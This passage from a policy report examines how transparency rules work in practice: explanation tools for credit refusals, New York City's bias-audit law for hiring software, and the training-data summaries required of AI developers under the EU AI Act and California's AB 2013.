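| Largest positive Shapley values | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

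Four tools, three from companies and one open-source, did well on the complex models. All four named the inputs with the largest positive Shapley values, the ones that raised the applicant's predicted risk most. They always beat both random and closely correlated inputs. Two other tools also used SHAP but did worse. They ranked inputs by the absolute size of the Shapley value, which can mean naming an input that counted in the applicant's favour. LIME tools did reasonably well on the logistic regression but were only slightly better than chance on the complex models.

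The best tool reversed only 15% of refusals on the complex models. When a model spreads its weight over hundreds of inputs, improving four of them rarely changes the outcome, especially for people far from the pass mark.

The researchers also used the tools to look for a realistic path to approval within a year. For the decision-tree model, the proposed changes would have got an average of 36% of applicants approved. The most successful tool reached 98%, but it changed an average of 235 inputs per person. For about a third of applicants, the path included none of the four inputs that the same tool had identified as reasons. As in the scorecard example, the principal reasons can be a poor guide to what would get someone approved.

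These tests cover only part of what goes into a notice. The credit bureau required the team to mask the names of some inputs, so the companies couldn't turn those inputs into the reasons an applicant would read. The models were also less refined than those lenders use, and the report doesn't identify which company supplied which tool.

### Why explanations disagree

Blattner and Spiess also counted how many of the four inputs any two tools had in common. On the logistic regression, pairs of tools that used the largest positive Shapley values shared an average of 2.4 inputs. On the complex models they shared 1.8, and pairs of LIME tools shared only 0.3. So an applicant could have received largely different reasons from two tools that had both passed the accuracy tests.

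Grouping inputs by the kind of information they contain, such as loan balances or credit limits, raised agreement among good tools on the complex models from 1.8 to about 2.3. Agreement reached 3.1 only with categories as broad as "mortgage" and "credit card", which would tell an applicant very little. These figures support a weaker claim than the report's conclusion that much of the disagreement disappears once similar inputs count as the same.

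Newer studies also find that explanation methods disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares how SHAP and LIME rank the inputs to a credit-risk model. The two methods share eight of their top ten inputs, but LIME's top input, owning a home, ranks eleventh under SHAP. These rankings describe the model as a whole, not one person's refusal, but the order matters when a lender gives only about four reasons.

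*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tests the effect of grouping one input, age, into bands without changing the trained model. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the conditions, the SHAP value for age changed substantially but the predicted category stayed the same. LIME was less sensitive to the bands, but its results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when the researchers repeated the same calculation. Data preparation can therefore affect the reasons computed for a decision.

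Some disagreements arise because "principal reason" has more than one sensible meaning. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a model raises an applicant's risk by 4 units if she has both a short credit history and high card use, but not if she has only one. Late payments add 3 units and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in her file.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk if only this factor improves |
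|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that lists the top two reasons by Shapley value names late payments and inquiries. If the card use figure is wrong, correcting it would help the applicant more than improving either of those factors, but she has no reason to check it because the notice leaves it out. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can miss factors that contributed to the refusal. If a model imposes a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one changes nothing, so the method attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Shapley values are suited to dividing responsibility for the refusal among the factors, while single changes are suited to finding an error to correct. The law gives some support to both purposes and doesn't rank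 them.

### Whether the law should name a technique

The history of proxy models is the best argument for leaving the technique open. Lenders could drop a bad method as soon as they recognised it, but if Regulation B had required that method, they might have had to keep using it long afterwards, until a regulator amended the rule. Different models also suit different techniques, and a legislature can hardly anticipate the next kind of model. Shanklin and colleagues also report that Wells Fargo has applied for a patent on the procedure that Nair and colleagues proposed, so a law requiring that procedure might oblige lenders to use a method that a competitor claimed to own.

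An open rule does not force a lender to give up a poor method. One of the five companies in the 2023 tests still based its answers on LIME. Lenders that keep up with the research can choose whichever of several defensible explanations is most convenient. A lender can also manipulate an explanation, and an applicant who sees only the finished notice cannot tell. Unintentional distortion is probably more common, since a lender may keep its software's default settings and never find out how much they affect the explanation.

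There is only weak evidence that naming a technique makes reasons comparable, which seems the obvious argument for naming one. All the best tools in the 2023 tests used the same technique, but they agreed on fewer than half of the reasons for complex models. A single tool also gives different reasons for different models. On average, the tools that used positive Shapley values named only 30% of the same inputs for the decision trees as for the large neural network. Lenders with different models should give different reasons, because a notice has to describe the model that made the decision.

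A law that required only "Shapley values" would be too strict for some models. It would also be too loose for every model, because it would let lenders rank reasons by absolute size, which did badly in the tests, and use any reference group. The reference group is a better candidate for a fixed rule. It can change the leading reason for many applicants, every lender that uses Shapley values has to choose one, and a sensible choice shouldn't go out of date when a better technique arrives. A regulator could choose people just above the pass mark, as with scorecards, but it would also have to specify how to sample them. Lenders would then have to update the group whenever they moved the pass mark, an inconvenience that leads some of them to use the maximum score instead.

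### Setting an accuracy test instead

The law could also allow any technique that passes a specified test. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) suggests that regulators take a step toward this by defining the key qualities of a trustworthy explanation tool. The CFPB's withdrawn footnote on validating explanations had the same aim.

The FinRegLab framework of 2026 describes a procedure that a regulator could adapt. For each reason in a refused applicant's notice, the lender swaps all the inputs behind that reason for those of a randomly chosen low-risk applicant and runs the model again. The predicted risk should fall, and the reason should move down the list. The lender repeats this with several low-risk applicants and averages the results. It then does the same for factors left out of the notice. If the swap for one of these factors lowers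 the predicted risk more than the swap for a stated reason, the lender has grounds to question its list.

Different tests favour different explanations. This procedure would count against the Shapley-based notice in Shanklin and colleagues' example, because improving card use lowers the risk more than improving late payments does. In the 2023 results for the logistic regression, LIME did better than positive Shapley values in the perturbation test, reversing 16% of refusals compared with 9%. It did worse in the neighbour test, where the model accepted 18% of LIME's matches compared with 9% for positive Shapley values. If a regulator adopted only one of these two tests, its choice would determine which technique it favoured.

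Choosing an accuracy test therefore means deciding what counts as a principal reason. A regulator is better placed to make that decision than thousands of lenders acting separately, because it can publish the choice, invite objections and apply it to everyone. It could also require both tests, so that a lender could not satisfy the rule by tuning its explanations to only one.

Choosing the pass mark requires as much care as choosing the test. Beating random inputs is too easy, since every tool did so in the neighbour test on the logistic regression. Beating closely correlated inputs is harder. On the complex models, the tools that used positive Shapley values did so every time, and the LIME tools did so in 56% of cases.

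Examiners could rerun such a test with the lender's model and records, which they can't do for a general duty to be accurate. But if a lender refused 200,000 people a year and its reasons passed for 95% of them, 10,000 people would still receive reasons that failed. The rule would have to specify whether the lender must correct those notices before sending them, have a person review the decisions, or stop using the model for applicants whose refusals it can't explain.

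## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

New York City's law on hiring software gives employers much less freedom than American lenders have in working out their reasons for refusing credit. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain tools must publish figures that an independent auditor has calculated with the city's own formula. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after two rounds of argument over the detailed rules. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The study found audit results at about one in twenty of the employers it checked.

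### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) defines such a tool as one that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. A computer must determine at least some of the inputs or weights, so the law does not cover a points formula that a manager wrote by hand.

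The tool must also "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which wrote the rules and enforces the law, interpreted this phrase narrowly. A tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human reviewers.

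Suppose two employers buy the same software. The first gives the software's score a weight of 40%, and interviews and experience 30% each. It needs an audit because the score counts more than any other factor. The second gives the score and interviews 40% each and experience 20%, so it doesn't need one. Each employer decides privately whether it needs an audit and doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

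Critics raised this problem before the rules were final. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments from January 2023. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" condition, because employers could use it to declare that the law didn't apply to them. Industry commenters wanted to keep the condition, and the city kept it in the final rules.

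### How an auditor calculates the impact ratio

The employer hires the auditor, who can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The auditor also can't work for the employer or the software vendor, or have a financial interest in either. Auditors don't need a licence or any particular training. An audit is valid for one year.

The auditor compares men with women, then the seven race and ethnicity categories that employers use in federal reports, and finally the 14 combinations of sex and race. If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor starts with each group's selection rate. Suppose it selects 120 of 400 men and 48 of 200 women:

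- Men: 120 ÷ 400 = 30%
- Women: 48 ÷ 200 = 24%
- Impact ratio for women: 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80

Men are the most selected group, so their ratio is 1.00. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the highest-scoring group.

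A ratio of 0.80 is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that investigates discrimination at work, generally treats a lower ratio as evidence that a selection method harms a group. If the tool in the example had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78.

Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum impact ratio. One of the example audits in the city's rules covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though the employer might be breaking other discrimination laws. A ratio can also be based on few people. The example includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median.

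### What employers must publish

Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit, or a link to one, on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It also gives the number of people whose sex or race the auditor didn't know. The employer must also post the date it started using the tool, and keep everything online for six months after last using it.

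Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use a tool and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the rules don't require the employer to provide one. Employers must also disclose, either online or within 30 days of a written request, what kind of data the tool uses, where the data comes from and how long they keep it.

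The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### What the ratio leaves out

A good impact ratio doesn't show that a tool can identify good employees. Software that scored applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.00 in a large sample but would be useless for hiring. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tested an AI interview app by answering only in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English competency. The required audit doesn't test for such failures. It also doesn't cover age or disability, so an employer could publish excellent figures for a tool that rejected nearly everyone over 50.

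For tools that give scores, the impact ratio is based on who scores above the median, which may not be the cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 50 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 15 of them are men, it selects 15% of the men and 5% of the women. The ratio at the actual cut-off is 0.33, and the employer doesn't have to publish it.

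The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide differences between employers.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.40 |
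| Pooled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 470 of 1,000 (47%) | 0.94 |

Employer B can lawfully publish 0.94. Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists at neither employer. If two employers each select men and women at equal rates, but most of the women apply to the employer with the lower selection rate and most of the men apply to the other, the pooled ratio for women will be well below 1.00.

### How many employers published

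Nobody knows how many audits exist, because the city keeps no public register. A month after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had found audits from 14 employers and five software vendors. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, the journalist Fleischer-Black reported finding only five companies' results by that September, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

Wright and colleagues then had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching as if they were applying for a job. Eighteen employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers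 sent only to applicants.

These figures don't show that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use hiring software, might use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have hidden an audit or decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law.

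Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some were probably right. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audit results. A ratio below 0.80 on a public website could help a rejected applicant or the EEOC build a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. An employer with a possibly biased tool also has a reason to conclude that it doesn't need an audit, like the firm in Coglianese and Lazer's example that was better off not studying its own processes.

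A longer search found more audits but still few employers. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes hundreds of hours spent looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Gerchick works at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on hiring discrimination. The search found 44 reports from 31 organisations, including some vendors that had no duty to publish. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and type of job. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had posted an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. Much of that software may legitimately fall outside the law's definition of tools that need an audit.

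### What the posted audits contained

The first audits looked reassuring, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected falling below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of their audits. The two results are closer than they seem, because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.80, as in the first study, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one. Selective publication may still have made the tools look better in the first study than they were.

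Missing data make the ratios less certain than they appear. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. In the example with 400 men and 200 women, suppose the tool also assessed 100 people whose sex was unknown to the auditor, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 48 of 300, or 16%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.64.

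Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. Assuming the worst case for each group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80, though they acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed that the missing people had the same mix of sex and race as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors applied the city's standard formula differently, which made their audits harder to compare. The city defines a group's impact ratio as its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1.00. Yet 54% of the audits contained a higher ratio, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

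The rules let an auditor exclude a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and this choice can change the published ratios. Suppose a tool screens 600 white and Black applicants, selecting 30% of the white applicants and 24% of the Black applicants, and also selects five of ten Native American applicants. If the auditor uses the Native American rate of 50% as the comparison, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.48. If the auditor leaves that group out of the comparison, the ratio is 0.80. An auditor who leaves the group out but still reports its ratio would publish 1.67 for Native American applicants.

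Some audits contained almost no information about how the tool treats real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports used it. One audit relied on applicant scores from a random number generator. Another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that audits of tools from the vendor HireVue on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included results from the same analyses. That may have been lawful, since the rules allow audits to pool data from several employers. It was unlawful to omit the date when the employer started using the tool, but the researchers couldn't find that date in 86% of the audits.

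### What auditors could check

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors supported the law's aim but didn't think it worked well. Their main practical difficulty was getting data. The law makes employers responsible for the audits, but the vendor often holds the records, and one auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get them.

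The rules also give little guidance on choosing records for an audit. The same auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that gave excellent results. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, though the interviewees understood the rules to forbid this. One client with no data on sex had assumed that half its applicants were women.

An independent auditor therefore gives less assurance than the term implies. Interviewees disagreed about whether an auditor may also advise the client on how to fix its problems, and in some early audits, another department of the same employer did the work. In financial auditing, by contrast, American law bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

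Auditors reported that the audit process had led clients to start documenting their systems and discussing how they used them. Wright and colleagues think this is the most likely way for the law to improve hiring. In this respect the law works like a management-based rule. But an employer that decides it has no covered tool may never go through the process.

### Whether applicants could use the results

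The Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often found nothing. Some employers had put the documents in website footers or among unrelated legal statements. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

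None of the 13 different reports in the study explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The law doesn't require a report to explain that a lower ratio means a larger disparity. An applicant who understood the ratio still couldn't compare the software with human reviewers, who may be more biased, because employers don't have to publish the same figures for them.

### How the city enforced the law

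The department relied mostly on complaints to find violations. Complaints were poorly suited to this law because its most serious violation is an employer's failure to make the required disclosures. An applicant who never receives a notice may not know that software assessed her, and even if she suspects it, she can't see how much weight the employer gave the score.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under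 the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

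The comparison is strong evidence that the department's checks were weak, but not that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The violations were only potential, and one company could account for several. The review also covered only companies that had published something, so employers that had wrongly decided they were exempt would not have been included.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it depended on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The changes it accepted included better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Without either step, the department has little basis for judging how common non-compliance is.

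Enforcement may have become tougher in 2026. Sam Levine, who used to head consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, now runs the department, which has a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). It isn't clear whether the department has brought a case under Local Law 144 since then, or whether the city plans to change the definition of a covered tool.

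### Scope or metric

Local Law 144 specified in detail what employers had to disclose and how, required an auditor to check the figures, and left the layout to employers. These requirements applied only after an employer had decided that its tool was covered, and nobody routinely checked that decision. European companies could similarly avoid requirements by saying that a person had taken part in a decision, an option American lenders don't have.

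Gerchick and colleagues' findings support a different explanation, that the prescribed metric was too narrow to inform anyone. This is largely right for job applicants. Even if every employer in the city had posted an audit, an applicant would have seen a ratio that might have been based on other companies' applicants and a cut-off the employer didn't use. The ratio also wouldn't have shown whether the tool worked. Full coverage would have been more useful to regulators and researchers, who could have looked for tools with low ratios at many employers and then demanded better data.

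Requiring ratios at each employer's real cut-off, calculated from that employer's applicants alone, would have made the few published audits much more informative, but it would not have fixed the law's low coverage. Such ratios would also have been stronger evidence in a discrimination case, so more employers might have arranged their hiring to stay outside the law. The choice of metric and employers' freedom to decide whether the law covered them therefore made each other's effects worse.

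The evidence can't show how many employers used that freedom improperly, and the city can't find out because of how it defined the law's scope. Perhaps few employers rely on software heavily enough to meet the definition. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues suggest requiring employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool.

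The city could require every large employer to file a short annual statement on whether it scores applicants with software and how it uses the scores. An employer that claimed the law didn't cover it would then have to explain why in writing, and the department could ask for the supporting records.

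## Training data summaries in the European Union and California

The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 both require AI developers to describe their training data. The AI Act makes developers fill in an official template, while AB 2013 lists twelve items and leaves the presentation to the developer. New York's earlier law on hiring software prescribed an exact audit formula but let each employer decide whether it needed an audit. The two training data laws give companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI much less room to argue that they are exempt. The comparison between these two laws is unusually close because the same companies are describing the same subject under both. But the European law also has much larger fines, which nobody could impose during its first year.

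### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Lawmakers wanted the summaries to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. On its own, "sufficiently detailed" is nearly as open as the GDPR's "meaningful information", but developers must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The fields in the table come from the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

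| Field | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Identity | The developer, the model and its version, its EU release date, and any model it builds on |
| Data types | Text, images, audio, video or other, with a size band and the kinds of content for each, the languages, and the latest collection date |
| Public datasets | The name of each "large" dataset and a link to it, and a general description of the rest |
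| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for which data types |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web crawling | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of website, and the top domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on users' prompts or on data from its other services, and which services |
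| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| Other sources | A description, for example of data labelled by hired workers |
| Processing | How it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content |

Some of these fields reveal very little about the largest models. The size bands for text are less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so a developer with 11 trillion tokens ticks the same box as one with 100 trillion. Developers may provide more detail, as the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) did when it ticked the top band for its open model Apertus 1.5 and added that it had used 17 trillion tokens.

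The template also defines a public dataset as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type that the developer used. If a developer takes 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, it must name each dataset that supplied more than 300 billion. No more than 33 datasets can exceed that threshold. If the developer used 40 datasets of equal size, each would make up 2.5% of the total, and the developer wouldn't have to name any of them.

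Developers must also list the top 10% of the website domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that crawled 20 million domains would have to list 2 million. The MLex article *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this requirement.

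The domain list covers only domains crawled by the developer or on its behalf. If the developer downloads a snapshot from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, it reports a public dataset and lists no domains. A newspaper's website could supply a great deal of text this way without appearing in the summary.

The Commission required the least detail about licensed data because it thought that trade secrets mattered most there and that rightsholders who license their work already know about the deal. Developers need only tick boxes for this data. An earlier draft that the AI Office (2025) presented would also have required the total size of the licensed data for each type. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future criticized the final version for using broad ranges instead of the precise figures the group had proposed.

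The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began. They may leave gaps in those summaries if they explain why they can't reasonably recover the information. If they train a model further on new data, they must update its summary every six months, or sooner after a major change. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a developer has completed the template correctly, but it won't check whether the developer used particular works.

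### California's twelve items

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since January 2022 and made available to Californians, with exceptions such as systems for operating aircraft. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it lists twelve items that the summary must include. The table compares these items with the European template.

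| California's item | Closest European field |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets, and top web domains |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None |
| 3. Number of data points, which may be a general range | Size band for each data type |
| 4. Types of data points | Kinds of content for each data type |
| 5. Whether copyright, trademark or patent law protects any of the data | No direct question |
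| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Whether it has licences from rightsholders |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Whether the developer used data from its users |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | None |
| 9. Any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | Respect for opt-outs, and removal of illegal content |
| 10. When the data were collected | Latest collection date, and period of crawling |
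| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | The same, with the names of the models that generated it |

California's list is in some ways more direct than the European template. For example, it requires developers to say whether their training data includes copyrighted material, while the European template only suggests mentioning copyright when describing smaller datasets. But copyright applies automatically when somebody creates a work, so nearly every developer that trains on web pages must answer yes, and that answer doesn't help a writer find out whose work the developer used. The European requirement to name datasets and domains would help more, if developers complied with it.

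The California law is vague because of a political compromise. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the bill changed after its introduction in January 2024. Opponents argued that it would expose trade secrets, that its terms were unclear and that it was technically hard to comply with. Legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges for the number of data points, and narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI.

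AB 2013 has no penalty clause and names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. A court might count one missing summary as many violations, so the total is hard to predict. Private plaintiffs can seek only an injunction or their money back, and they must show that the missing disclosure cost them money, which is much harder than showing that a developer copied their work.

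### The year before European enforcement

By the time Shen and colleagues wrote, soon after AB 2013 took effect, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted California summaries. None had published a European summary, although that requirement had taken effect five months earlier and came with a template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised major developers for releasing new models without using the template, and quoted Google's general description of the data sources for Gemini 3 Pro. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no European summaries.

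The most likely explanation is that the California summary was easy to write and already due, while the European one took more work and no one could yet penalize developers for failing to publish it. A precise form may even have delayed publication, because leaving a required field blank gives regulators evidence of noncompliance.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for European summaries using search engines, AI tools, model pages and technical reports. By January 2026 they had found four, along with a similar document from Microsoft that wasn't labelled as a public summary.

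They scored each one on up to 242 questions about the template's fields and the document itself, skipping any that didn't apply. An answer earned 1 if sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if missing or unhelpful, and important questions carried more weight. The researchers combined the scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness into a transparency grade, and those for accessibility and comprehension into a usefulness grade. One researcher scored each document and another checked the result.

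| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness | A fault the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) | Some irrelevant information |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) | Sent readers to other documents for its data sources |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) | No contact details for the company |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) | A missing field on synthetic data |
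| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) | Missing sections and irrelevant answers |

When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft wrote that it followed the laws on personal information. The other four show that the template is workable, even for small organisations. But several of them had little to hide, and the grades measure how well developers completed the fields that applied to them, which can differ from how much a reader learns. For example, Bria AI trains only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little, so it earned an A for usefulness without having to name any licensors.

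The grades also don't measure legal compliance, because the researchers counted optional fields as mandatory. They don't show whether the published documents are accurate either, because the researchers couldn't compare them with the training data. The researchers hadn't yet tested the scoring method with copyright holders or regulators. Mozilla, where Gahntz works, funded the study.

### After enforcement began

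The AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group at Trinity College Dublin, has kept searching for summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries on 7 August, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, of which the lab had graded 64. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which the lab had found none.

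The number of documents probably rose from five to 80 because enforcement was approaching, although developers also released many new models in that time. The template didn't change, so it can't explain the increase. The two December figures don't give a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models, a summary listed as missing may exist somewhere hard to find, and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary.

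Enforcement seems to have made reluctant developers publish summaries, but not to have made them disclose much. In August the lab gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By December, only 11 of the 64 graded summaries had a usefulness grade of B+ or better, and none of those 11 came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Meta.

The lab's most serious finding in August was that no developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but didn't state which version they used. The archive publishes new versions regularly, so a copyright holder can't check whether her pages were included without knowing the version. Mistral omitted the names of its crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them. xAI's section on illegal content didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material.

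Other answers were too vague to commit the developer to anything. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain point, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a filtering method. The lab also struggled to find the documents. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. A Spanish blog post, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026), adds that the copyright and transparency questions focused on companies that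 had published no summary or had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office, but that detail needs better confirmation. No fine over a training data summary appears to have followed so far.

### The same developers under both laws

The table sets the California postings, as Shen and colleagues described them in early 2026, beside the AI Accountability Lab's results from December.

| Developer | California | European Union |
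|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A short document naming broad kinds of source | Six graded summaries, all C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness; four models without one |
| Google | One brief statement for all its generative AI services | Two graded summaries, both C+ and C; 14 models without one |
| Anthropic | The most detailed of the three, attempting every item | Eight graded summaries, C or C+ and D+; six models without one |
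| xAI | A lawsuit; Shen and colleagues report no posting | Two graded summaries, C or C+ and C; no model listed as missing |

OpenAI's California document states that the company uses public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The text would still work with a competitor's name on it, so it fails the crude test of specificity. Anthropic's document describes some of its methods for acquiring and processing data. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the three documents was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data, or to change how developers train their models.

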